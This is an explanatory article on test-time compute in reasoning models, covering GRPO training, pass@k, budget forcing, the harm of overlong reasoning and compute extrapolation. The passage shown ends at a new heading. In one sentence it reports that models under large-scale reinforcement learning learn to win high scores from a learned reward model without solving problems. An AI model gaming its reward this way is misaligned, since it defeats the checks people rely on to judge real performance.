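# Test-time compute in reasoning models, and whether reinforcement learning teaches them to search

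## What do test-time compute, search and end-to-end reinforcement learning mean?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before it answers. Developers train it to do this mainly by reinforcement learning, in which they let it attempt problems and reward the attempts that succeed. OpenAI's o1 made reasoning models popular in 2024. By July 2026, they were a standard part of new releases, according to *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, for example, came with five or six settings for how much working the model does.

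Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to work on one problem, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Researchers disagree about how far extra test-time compute improves answers and about where the procedures that use it come from. For example, some models in programming contests check a fast program against a slow, simple one, and researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning produced this method or people put it there.

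### How a language model produces text

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of one. It first computes a score s(i) for each token i, and the scores become probabilities by the rule

p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(s(j)/T)

where T, the temperature, controls how adventurous the choice is. A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring token and a high one spreads it out. The sampling program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers on different runs. And since every token takes another pass through the model, the length of the text is a rough measure of the compute spent.

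A chain of thought is the text that a model writes before its final answer, and the model samples it in the same way as any other text. It can help because each new token depends on everything already written, so later steps can use earlier results, and the model can write a correction after a wrong step. Raschka warns against taking the word "reasoning" literally here. It means that the model writes intermediate steps, whether or not anything like human reasoning produces them.

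### Three ways to spend more compute on one problem

All the replies a model could write to a prompt form a tree. The prompt is the root, each branch adds a token, and each leaf is a finished answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods by where in this tree they use the extra compute.

Test-time compute can go into one longer chain of reasoning, which is called sequential scaling. The model may write a longer chain on its own, or a controlling program may suppress the end marker or append a phrase that makes the model continue. This is simple to organise because there is only one chain. For the same reason, if the chain starts from a misconception, it can recover only if the model revises its earlier steps.

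Test-time compute can also be spent on parallel scaling, in which the model makes N separate attempts and a rule chooses or combines the answers. If there is a test suite, the rule can keep a program that passes. If answers are short and easy to compare, like the numerical answers in a mathematics contest, it can take the most frequent one. If neither option is available, a trained scoring model can rank the candidates. Anything that judges a candidate in this way is called a verifier, and its quality limits the method. With an imperfect scorer, a larger pool contains more wrong answers that happen to score well. Hariri and colleagues note that accuracy can therefore fall as N grows.

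Search over partial solutions uses compute earlier, before the solutions are finished. A program keeps several beginnings, scores each, extends the promising ones and drops the others. Beam search keeps a fixed number of beginnings at every stage. Monte Carlo tree search divides its effort between branches that have scored well and branches it has rarely tried. Ideally, the score estimates the chance that continuing from a given beginning will produce a correct solution. Accurate estimates keep the program from using much compute on hopeless beginnings. If the estimates are poor, the program may prune every branch that leads to a correct answer, and no later computation can recover it.

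Practical systems often mix these methods. Parallel scaling and search over partial solutions both follow a hand-designed strategy, meaning a procedure that someone has written into a scaffold. The scaffold is the code and prompts around the model that direct its sampling, tools, checking and submissions. A single chain of thought can look much the same from outside, as the model tries an approach, abandons it and tries another. But it is still one path in the tree of tokens, and calling it "search" doesn't establish that it is search.

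### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate supplied texts, such as worked solutions from a stronger model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs only problems and an automatic check. The model attempts a problem, and the check either compares its final answer with a known one or runs the model's program on tests. The attempt receives a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if not. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines the aim as maximising the expected reward over the training problems.

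Reinforcement learning is end-to-end when it rewards only the final result and leaves the steps in between to the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero from its base model by reinforcement learning alone. It added a second reward for keeping the working and the answer inside the proper tags, but did not constrain the content of the working (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). It also chose not to use a trained scoring model to judge reasoning tasks because, in its experience, models under large-scale reinforcement learning learn to get high scores from such a model without solving the problem.

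The algorithm behind R1-Zero is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network of similar size to predict how much reward to expect, and measures each attempt against the prediction. GRPO does without the second network and measures attempts against one another. For each question the model produces a group of G rollouts (complete attempts), the verifier assigns them rewards r₁ to r_G, and each rollout i receives an advantage:

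Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Training then makes the tokens in a rollout more likely if the rollout's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage. Two mechanisms limit how much training changes the model. The first clips the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so that moving the ratio past a set limit doesn't improve the training objective any further. The second is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, which some later versions leave out.

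If 4 rollouts are correct in a group of 16, the size DeepSeek-AI used, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. If only one rollout were correct, its advantage would be about +3.87, so training reinforces a correct rollout more strongly when correct rollouts are rare.

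If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call these groups silent. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of size G is silent with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With a 1% success rate and groups of 16, 85% of groups are silent. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, they put the silent share at 44% for groups of 8.

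They also prove that, with rewards of 1 and 0, the GRPO update on a question equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards multiplied by the difference between the average direction that favours the correct rollouts and the average direction that favours the wrong ones. This multiplier is 0.433 in the example above and peaks at 0.5, when half the group is right. Two well-known variants change the multiplier. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, which would make the advantages in the example +0.75 and −0.25. DAPO discards groups whose rewards are all equal, for which the multiplier is zero, and samples other questions in their place.

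This arithmetic shows how a model could acquire a strategy that nobody specified. Suppose that in a few rollouts in a group, the model happens to test its program before submitting it, and that those rollouts are correct more often than the rest. Their tokens, including those used for testing, then get a positive advantage more often than a negative one, and testing becomes more common. A phrase that doesn't affect correctness gets the same advantage when it appears in a correct rollout, but it should gain little over many groups because it appears just as often in failures.

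By the same arithmetic, a habit that never occurs in any rollout cannot earn reward, and a problem that the model never solves provides no signal. Neither limit is necessarily permanent, because practice on easier problems changes the model, which may then occasionally solve a problem it never solved before. Spreading one reward over a very long text is also difficult. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, trained a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano on rollouts of up to 255,000 tokens with a single reward at the end. They suspect that this difficulty is one reason reinforcement learning improved only modestly on supervised fine-tuning.

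### Counting successes with pass@k

A model may solve a problem only once in twenty attempts, so researchers report success as a function of the number of attempts rather than as a yes or no. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues gave it its standard form in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), where they tested Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI.

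One could draw exactly k attempts per problem and record whether any passed, but the result would swing a good deal from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues instead draw n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain nothing but failures. Averaging over the problems of a benchmark gives the reported figure. For the 16 rollouts with 4 correct, pass@1 is 4/16, or 0.25, and pass@4 is 1 − 495/1820, about 0.73. From k = 13 upwards the estimate is 1, since there are only 12 failures to choose from. The tempting shortcut of putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k would give 0.68 for pass@4, and on average that shortcut comes out too low.

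The estimate assumes that attempts are independent draws from the same model on the same prompt, and that n is reasonably large relative to k. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that use the number of test cases for a single program as n, which violates the independence assumption. Candidates from a search over partial solutions are not independent either, because they share their beginnings.

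Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k describes what would happen if an oracle that knew the tests picked the best of k attempts. A version of Codex with extra fine-tuning solved 37.7% of their 164 problems with one attempt, and 77.5% with 100 attempts and the tests to choose among them. When they instead picked the attempt to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%. A high pass@k therefore shows that the model's attempts include correct answers, but a user without a good verifier may never see them. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature rose from 0.2 for a single attempt to 0.8 for 100, where more varied attempts help.

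### Contest programming as a test bed

In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI (2025) uses programming contest problems to test reasoning because they require algorithmic thinking and can be graded automatically. A problem statement describes a task, limits the size of the input and usually shows a few examples. The contestant submits a program, and the grading system runs it on hidden tests with time and memory limits.

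A program can therefore fail by giving a wrong output or by being too slow. A brute-force program, which tries every possibility, is often easy to write and right on small inputs, but it runs out of time on large ones. A faster program relies on a cleverer idea and is easier to get wrong. A contestant who writes both can run them on small random inputs and compare the outputs, and any difference exposes a mistake. The dispute over what reinforcement learning teaches centres on this strategy.

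The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a two-day contest for individuals. In 2025 it had six problems worth 100 points each, and contestants could submit at most 50 solutions per problem. Each problem has subtasks with different limits on the input, so a correct but slow program can still earn some of the points. Under IOI 2026's *Contest Rules*, a program that exceeds the time or memory limit on a test case gets 0 for that case, and a submission's score on a subtask is its lowest score on any test case in it, unless the problem specifies a different rule. The contestant keeps the best score on each subtask across all submissions. In an example from IOI 2025's *Contest Rules*, one submission earns 30 points on one subtask and 10 on another, a later submission earns 0 and 40, and the total is 70.

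With a limit of 50 submissions, a system that samples thousands of programs must choose well among them as well as solve the problems. The grading system shows contestants the score for each submission, and a scaffold can feed those scores back to the model. About one contestant in twelve receives a gold medal. In 2025, according to Ficek and colleagues, a gold medal required 438.3 of the 600 points.

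The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) gives no partial credit. At the 2025 World Finals, teams of three had five hours and one computer to solve 12 problems, and a problem counted only if a submission passed every hidden test. Teams were ranked by the number of problems they solved. Ties went to the team with less penalty time, which was the time taken to reach each accepted solution plus 20 minutes for every wrong submission before it. The top four teams won gold. Teams learn much less from a failed ICPC submission than from a set of IOI subtask scores, so trial and error is less useful.

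Codeforces, a website that hosts live contests, rates participants by their results against one another. OpenAI calculates the ratings it reports for its models from simulated contests that apply the full tests and limits. A rating of 808 was at the 11th percentile of competitors, 1,673 at the 89th and 2,724 at the 99.8th. OpenAI used contests held after its models' data cut-off, because solutions to older problems are public and may have been in the training data.

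### Three claims in the word "emergent"

OpenAI's paper on contest programming states that in o3, o1's successor, "complex test-time reasoning strategies emerged naturally from end-to-end RL", and contrasts them with human-defined strategies. "Emerged" can be read as three different claims, each of which needs different evidence.

The scaffold claim is that neither the code around the model nor the reward specifies the strategy. Someone who can read the scaffold, the prompts and the reward can check this claim. A scaffold that lets the model run code is consistent with the claim if nothing in the scaffold directs the model to compare two programs. OpenAI's contrast with human-defined strategies is relevant to this claim.

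The training-example claim is that nobody gave the model examples of the strategy to imitate. This is closer to what DeepSeek-AI means by emergent reasoning patterns, and it fits R1-Zero, which had no supervised fine-tuning before its reinforcement learning. It fits the released R1 less well, because DeepSeek-AI first trained that model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. Checking the claim requires inspecting the fine-tuning data and, on a strict reading, the text from which the model first learned language. That text probably includes solutions to contest problems, since Chen and colleagues counted more than ten public code repositories with Codeforces solutions in 2021.

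The base-model claim is the most demanding. It is that the model did not use the strategy at all before reinforcement learning, so training introduced it rather than just making it more frequent. Testing this requires sampling the base model many times, because a small sample can miss a rare strategy. A strategy that appears in 3% of attempts will be missing from a batch of 100 about one time in twenty.

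Evidence for the scaffold claim is not evidence for the other two. Ficek and colleagues included in their fine-tuning data traces in which a stronger model improves an earlier solution, to familiarize their own models with the kind of refinement their scaffold would later require. If one of those models still refined its solutions without the scaffold, the scaffold claim would be true of it and the training-example claim false. R1-Zero could be a different case, with no worked examples in fine-tuning but a habit of self-checking already present in its base model. Fine-tuning on examples can also teach a habit that the base model lacked, in which case the base-model claim is true and the training-example claim false.

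## Does a longer chain of thought raise accuracy, and where does the gain stop?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. The number of layers, or depth, therefore limits how many operations the model can perform in sequence before it produces the next token. Wider layers let the model do more work in parallel but don't add sequential steps.

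Some problems need many steps in sequence. Suppose someone shuffles five cups with a thousand swaps and asks where each cup ended up. A model that answers immediately has to combine all thousand swaps within its fixed number of layers. If it writes down the arrangement after every swap, it only has to apply one swap at a time to the last arrangement it wrote.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, make this precise using Boolean circuits, networks of simple logic gates. They prove that a transformer with fixed depth and fixed numerical precision that answers without intermediate steps can compute only functions in AC⁰, a class whose circuits have the same number of layers however long the input is. If the transformer first writes T intermediate tokens, it can compute any function that a circuit with T gates can compute,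 as long as its internal vectors grow with the logarithm of the input length. The cup problem lies outside AC⁰, so no transformer with fixed depth and precision can solve it for every number of swaps without intermediate steps.

The number of written steps has to grow fast enough with the size of the problem. Li and colleagues show that a number of steps proportional to the length of the input is enough for the cup problem, while a number proportional to its logarithm leaves the transformer inside AC⁰. For an input of 1,000 tokens, these are about 1,000 steps and about 10. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) similarly concludes that a logarithmic chain adds little power, while a linear one adds substantially more on sequential problems.

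Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four tasks. A shallow transformer can do one of them, modular addition, in parallel. The other three, which include combining permutations and repeatedly squaring a number, appear to require sequential steps. On those three, transformers without a chain of thought needed great depth or failed, while those with one succeeded once their depth passed a small threshold.

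The theorem concerns what a transformer can express, so it guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that a chain of thought in ordinary English uses its tokens in this way. It also assumes that every step is correct, and it gives no reason to expect a gain from writing more steps than the problem needs. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models gain from a longer chain of thought, and at what length the gain stops.

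### Accuracy against the logarithm of compute

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, plots the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics exam of 15 questions, against reinforcement learning compute in one chart and test-time compute in another. Accuracy climbs smoothly in both charts, which use a logarithmic scale for compute. With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 exams, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training.

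The improvement was uneven across subjects. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, OpenAI measured an increase from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics but only from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology. This may be because the physics questions depend more on long derivations and the biology questions more on recall. But the comparison is between two models, so it mixes the effect of longer reasoning with the effect of training.

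A straight line on a logarithmic axis means that accuracy follows

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(C)

where C is the compute and b is the number of points that a tenfold increase buys. To gain g more points, one has to multiply C by 10^(g/b). Suppose b is 20 and a model answers 40% of problems at a cost of $1 each. It then costs $10 per problem to reach 60% and $100 to reach 80%. The first 20 points cost an extra $9 and the next 20 cost an extra $90.

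Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) argues that many readers of OpenAI's o1 charts missed that a straight line on them means compute must rise exponentially for accuracy to rise steadily. The horizontal axis is logarithmic on these charts, whereas most logarithmic charts use that scale on the vertical axis, where a straight line means exponential growth. Accuracy also can't exceed 100%, so over a wide enough range of compute the line becomes an S-curve.

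The essay also points out that running a model many times and keeping the best result produces much the same straight stretch between about 20% and 80% accuracy. The shape alone therefore doesn't establish that o1 used its compute better than brute force would. A better method would show up as a steeper line or a higher plateau. Forethought guesses that o1 did use its compute better, but OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis, so nobody outside the company can check how much compute each gain took. Comparisons between models can have a similar problem. In the first results for o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, the version of o3 that used the most compute used more than 1,000 times as much per task as the version of o1 that used the least, and no two versions used the same amount.

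Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest early experiment on reasoning length in *s1*. They fine-tuned an existing 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from a Google model, which took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. They then controlled how long the model reasoned using a method they call budget forcing. To shorten the reasoning, their program inserts the marker that ends it, followed by "Final Answer:". To lengthen it, the program suppresses that marker and appends the word "Wait". In one example, the model first counts two r's in "raspberry", then rereads the question after the inserted "Wait" and finds the third.

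Budget forcing raised accuracy from 50.0% to 56.7% on AIME 2024 (two more problems out of 30), from 56.6% to 59.6% on GPQA Diamond (six more out of 198) and from 92.6% to 93.0% on MATH500 (two more out of 500 competition problems). These gains are modest, and the one on AIME is small enough to be luck. The gain had flattened out by the time the program had forced the model to continue six times. Muennighoff and colleagues report that suppressing the end marker too often can make the model repeat itself.

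More recent models keep improving with far larger token budgets. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested frontier models on seven benchmarks with different token limits, as reported in The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. On two software engineering benchmarks, success rates rose by about 25 percent when the limit increased from one million to ten million tokens. On mathematical and academic questions, they rose by about 22 percent up to five million tokens. About 8 percent of the cybersecurity tasks needed more than ten million tokens, and the newest models were still improving above 100 million. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model plateaued within the standard budget.

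These budgets differ from effort settings like those of GPT-5.6 because AISI tested agents, which are models that can run commands and read the results as they go. A long run therefore contains new information from outside the model as well as longer reasoning. According to The Decoder, AISI found that extra compute helped most where an agent could check its own work, for example by running a program, and barely helped where feedback was missing or late.

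AISI concludes that a model's capability is a curve over test-time compute, and that a score taken while the curve is still rising is only a lower bound. The curve seems to level off eventually. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found a plateau past some number of tokens in every release period it examined. It also found that models trained with more compute scored higher at any test-time budget. Making up for a tenfold cut in training compute took about 25 times (10^1.4) as much test-time compute.

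### Why long answers are often wrong

Many studies find that wrong answers are longer on average than right ones. This can happen even if extra length always helps, because models write more on hard problems and also get more of them wrong.

A model's long answers can be less accurate than its short ones even when length raises accuracy, because the model may write more on harder problems. Suppose it gets 90% of easy problems right with short answers and 25% of hard problems right with long ones, but would get only 20% of the hard problems right if it had to answer them briefly. The extra length then adds five percentage points on the hard problems. To measure the effect of length, researchers therefore have to vary it themselves and compare results on the same problems.

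Even that comparison can mislead if researchers choose among answers after the model has written them. *Thinking Long, but Short* (Metel, Cui and colleagues, 2026) recounts a second result from the s1 study. Muennighoff and colleagues used the same model that had gained from budget forcing, but instead of forcing it to continue, they sampled answers until one fitted a given length. Accuracy fell as that length increased. They suggest that an attempt is short when the model starts on the right path, and long when it starts with a mistake and struggles to recover. If so, the long attempts are less accurate because they began with a mistake, and cutting them short would not have corrected it.

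*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tests whether models can tell if a statement follows from a set of facts and rules. At the greatest depth, a typical problem has 95 rules and 268 facts. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed below 20,000 output tokens at every depth, and their output grew only modestly as the problems became deeper. Qwen3.5's output kept growing, apparently without its derivations getting better. Here too, the experiment measured output length without controlling it, so it can't establish how Qwen3.5 would have done with fewer tokens, even though the extra ones look wasteful.

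The confound also affects comparisons over time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training as its accuracy rose, but training changed both, so the growth alone is not evidence that length caused the improvement. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes a similar distinction about costs. A newer model may use more compute because it completes larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or because it uses more on a task of the same size. Only the second improves performance through extra test-time compute. AISI's measurements include a large effect of the first kind. In The Decoder's round figures, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human expert a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week, so token use grows faster than human time.

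### When forced reasoning does harm

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, used budget forcing to look for a point at which accuracy falls. They tested s1-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. They set the length themselves and gave both models the same problems at every budget, which is the right design for the question. They report these accuracies:

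| Token budget | R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

Most of the gain comes early, and both models are most accurate at 12,000 tokens. R1-32B gains more than 27 points by then. Accuracy then falls by 0.9 points for R1-32B (about half a problem out of 60) and 1.8 points for s1-32B (about one problem).

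There are also reasons to doubt the numbers. Zhou and colleagues say they sampled at temperature 0 to get deterministic outputs. With one answer per problem, accuracy on 60 problems must be a multiple of 1/60, but the reported 55.8% corresponds to 33.5 correct answers. A more serious problem is their count of how often R1-32B's answer changed from right to wrong between each starting budget and 16,000 tokens. This count can only shrink as the starting budget rises, because fewer changes remain to be counted, and it should be zero at 16,000. The reported count instead rises from 31 at 1,000 tokens to 83 at 16,000, so either the table or its description is wrong.

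To check that budget forcing had not caused the decline, Zhou and colleagues ran R1-32B without it. Accuracy was 71.9% on answers below 4,000 tokens and 44.7% on answers above 12,000. But they note that 78% of the long answers were to problems in the two hardest levels. The check therefore can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, and a model that always benefited from longer answers could have produced the same figures.

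Their reading of individual cases is more informative about how harm could happen. They examined 80 cases in which a right answer became wrong. In 54, the model explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it. In one, it had found 220 by a standard count, then considered whether it had double-counted and changed the answer to 198. In another 16, it tried a second valid method but made a mistake carrying it out. In the last 10, the text became repetitive and unfocused.

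A little arithmetic shows why checking of this kind could help on some problems and hurt on others. Suppose that each extra round of checking corrects a wrong answer with probability a and spoils a right one with probability b. If accuracy is p before a round, it is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

after it, and over many rounds it approaches a/(a + b). If a is 10% and b is 5%, that limit is 67%. Problems on which the model starts at 40% improve with more rounds, and problems on which it starts at 90% get worse. This would fit the finding by Zhou and colleagues that accuracy on the easiest problems in MATH-500 peaked at around 1,000 tokens and on the hardest at around 7,500. It would also fit AISI's finding that compute helps most when agents can test their work, since a test result gives the model less reason to abandon a right answer.

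Forcing a model to continue many times causes a different failure. When Metel and colleagues applied budget forcing to two small models that DeepSeek-AI had trained on R1's outputs, average accuracy over five reasoning tasks first rose and then fell, and the output became repetitive. They cite Zeng and colleagues, who inserted "Wait" or "Alternatively" into the reasoning of several models and often saw accuracy fall or, at best, rise at first and then fluctuate.

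Metel and colleagues suspect that the model loses focus because it has to attend to a growing number of repetitive and contradictory revisions. A language model normally stores intermediate results for every earlier token and uses them to produce the next one. Their remedy, Min-Seek, keeps only the results for the prompt, the first stretch of reasoning and the shortest revision so far. It keeps the shortest revision because shorter reasoning is right more often. It also renumbers the positions of what it keeps, so the model can continue past its usual maximum length.

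Metel and colleagues report that accuracy with Min-Seek stayed stable over a wide range of lengths and exceeded the best result from budget forcing. Min-Seek also makes the model write more and more, so if length itself caused the decline, accuracy should have fallen here as well. The result suggests that the decline comes from the accumulated text that the model attends to, at least in these two models, which have 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

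On some tasks, longer reasoning lowers accuracy even when the model doesn't get stuck in a loop. Gema and colleagues looked for such tasks in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). In one, the model has to say how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, but the prompt also contains irrelevant details such as a probability. Claude models became more distracted by these details as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's reasoning models resisted the distraction better, but when the wording resembled a familiar problem, they tended to apply that problem's solution. In a task about predicting students' grades, longer reasoning shifted some models from sensible predictors, such as hours of study, towards less relevant ones. Giving them a few worked examples largely corrected this.

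Gema and colleagues set the reasoning budget in some experiments. In others they let the model choose how long to reason, drew five answers to each question and ranked them by length. Because this ranking compares answers to the same question, differences in difficulty between questions can't skew it, though long attempts may still be those that began badly. The budget experiments don't have that weakness. The researchers built the tasks to provoke failures, so their results show that longer reasoning can lower accuracy, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

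### Errors over many steps

Even a small error rate adds up over many steps. A model that makes a mistake in 1% of steps and never corrects one will complete 100 steps without a mistake with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 500 steps, the probability is below 1%. If the error rate is ε, the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of steps n, as (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−εn) when ε is small.

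Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, found a decline of roughly this shape. They tested five models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models had to add a list of numbers, check whether brackets match, decide whether a string contains an even or odd number of ones, or find the element at a given position in a list. For each task and each size n, from 2 to 500 items, they generated 100 random problems. They fitted the success rate with

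p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × e^(−n/ν)

Here p₀ is the success rate at problem size zero, and p∞ is the floor that the rate approaches on very large problems. The decay scale ν is the problem size n at which the gap between the success rate and the floor has shrunk to about 37% of its starting value.

For addition, ν was 26.4 in the smallest model and 363.5 in the largest. If independent mistakes explained the whole decline, the error rate per number would be about 4% in the smallest model and 0.3% in the largest. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied ν by about 1.6, so larger models could handle longer lists, but with diminishing returns. In correct answers, the number of tokens grew with the size of the problem, and Laber and colleagues found no strong evidence that larger models needed fewer tokens.

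An exponential curve doesn't establish that independent mistakes caused it, and the study leaves the cause open. It counted an answer as wrong if the model was still reasoning after 75,000 tokens, so some failures may be unfinished work rather than mistakes. The accuracy floor also has different causes in different models. On the bracket task, which has only two possible answers, the larger models levelled off near 50%, the score from guessing. The smaller ones fell close to zero because they often gave no answer.

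In this study the researchers varied the size of the problem and let the models choose how much to write, so it doesn't measure how a longer chain would have affected accuracy on the same problem. Simple arithmetic suggests that a longer chain might help more on tasks with many steps. If a model with a 1% error rate per step spent extra tokens on checks that caught nine in ten mistakes, its error rate would fall to 0.1% and its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake would rise from 37% to about 90%. On a five-step task, the same checks would raise success from 95% to 99.5%, and they could cancel that gain by changing a few right answers to wrong ones.

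The same arithmetic is relevant to *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple that set off a wide dispute. They tested models on four kinds of puzzle of adjustable size and checked every move with a simulator. On small puzzles, models without long reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. As puzzles neared the size at which reasoning models failed completely, these models also began to write less, although they were far from their token limit. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted this as a fundamental limit on how reasoning effort scales with difficulty.

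In a reply that same year, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen objected that some of the puzzles made success impossible. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. The models had to list every move, and the shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Another was a river crossing in which pairs of travellers share a boat under certain restrictions. It has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the study counted the models' answers as failures. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models succeeded.

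The objection about unsolvable instances is correct, but the one about output length explains only part of the collapse. Fifteen disks require 32,767 moves. At five tokens per move, the list alone would take more than 160,000 tokens, well above the models' limit of 64,000. But the models were already failing at around ten disks, which require only 1,023 moves, or about 5,000 tokens. Accumulating errors could account for these failures, since a model that gets 99.9% of moves right would produce a flawless list of 1,023 moves only 36% of the time. They are a poorer explanation for the river crossing, where a model that could solve five disks in 31 moves failed on three pairs, which need only 11, so solution length is evidently not the only thing that makes a puzzle hard for these models.

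### Budgets beyond those used in training

Training may determine where these plateaus occur. A model trained only with chains of up to 100,000 tokens may be unable to make good use of a million. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes methods that improve results only up to the compute per task used in training from methods that keep improving results beyond it. He calls this continued improvement compute extrapolation.

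He measures it from a reference budget N, chosen so that 99% of all training compute went to tasks that used at most N each. Using the largest training budget instead would make the measure depend on outliers. In his example, every task in a training run uses 10¹⁷ operations except one that uses 10²¹. The model can't have learned much from that one task, so a gain at 10²¹ operations at test time should still count as extrapolation. But the definition counts it that way only if the run includes at least about a million ordinary tasks, because the outlier uses as much compute as 10,000 of them and has to fit within the excluded 1%.

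Tillman describes extrapolation by its ceiling and its slope. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. If a model improves up to 20 times N and no further, its ceiling is 20. The slope compares the gain beyond N with the gain that the earlier trend would predict. Let f be the curve fitted to performance at budgets below N. At a larger budget C, the slope is the number p for which

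f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)]

equals the measured performance. Suppose the curve reaches 50% at N and predicts 60% at ten times N. If the model actually scores 56%, the slope is 0.6. A slope of 1 means that the old trend continues, and a slope of 0 means that the extra compute adds nothing. Tillman expects the slope to fall as the budget moves further from N.

Tillman holds that there is fairly good evidence that o1 and R1 lacked compute extrapolation, and that laboratories began to master it only within the past twelve months, perhaps only in some domains. OpenAI's chart for o1 shows accuracy rising throughout, but this doesn't contradict him, because the axis has no numbers and the entire line could lie below N. Under budget forcing, s1 stopped gaining after about six forced continuations, and R1-32B gained little after 8,000 tokens. These plateaus fit his view but are weak evidence for it,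 because both models learned long reasoning by imitating another model's text, while his claim concerns models trained by reinforcement learning. Inserting "Wait" also makes the models spend compute in a different way from the one they learned.

A low ceiling may also not be permanent. Tillman expects that managing a model's context better and using several agents together will raise it. Min-Seek is a small example of better context management, since it kept accuracy stable at lengths where ordinary budget forcing failed, without further training. AISI's finding that the newest models still improve above 100 million tokens may be an example of extrapolation on a much larger scale. Outsiders can't confirm this because they don't know how much compute those models used per task in training.

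## What do repeated sampling and explicit search add?

A chain of thought that starts from a mistake may never recover, however long it runs. Sampling again gives the model a fresh start. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a probability p = 1% of being correct, 100 attempts include at least one correct answer about 63% of the time, and 300 attempts do about 95% of the time. Each additional attempt multiplies the chance that every attempt fails by 0.99, so that chance falls exponentially with the number of attempts, k.

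The average of this probability over a benchmark is called coverage, and it is the same quantity as the benchmark's pass@k.

### Coverage over thousands of attempts

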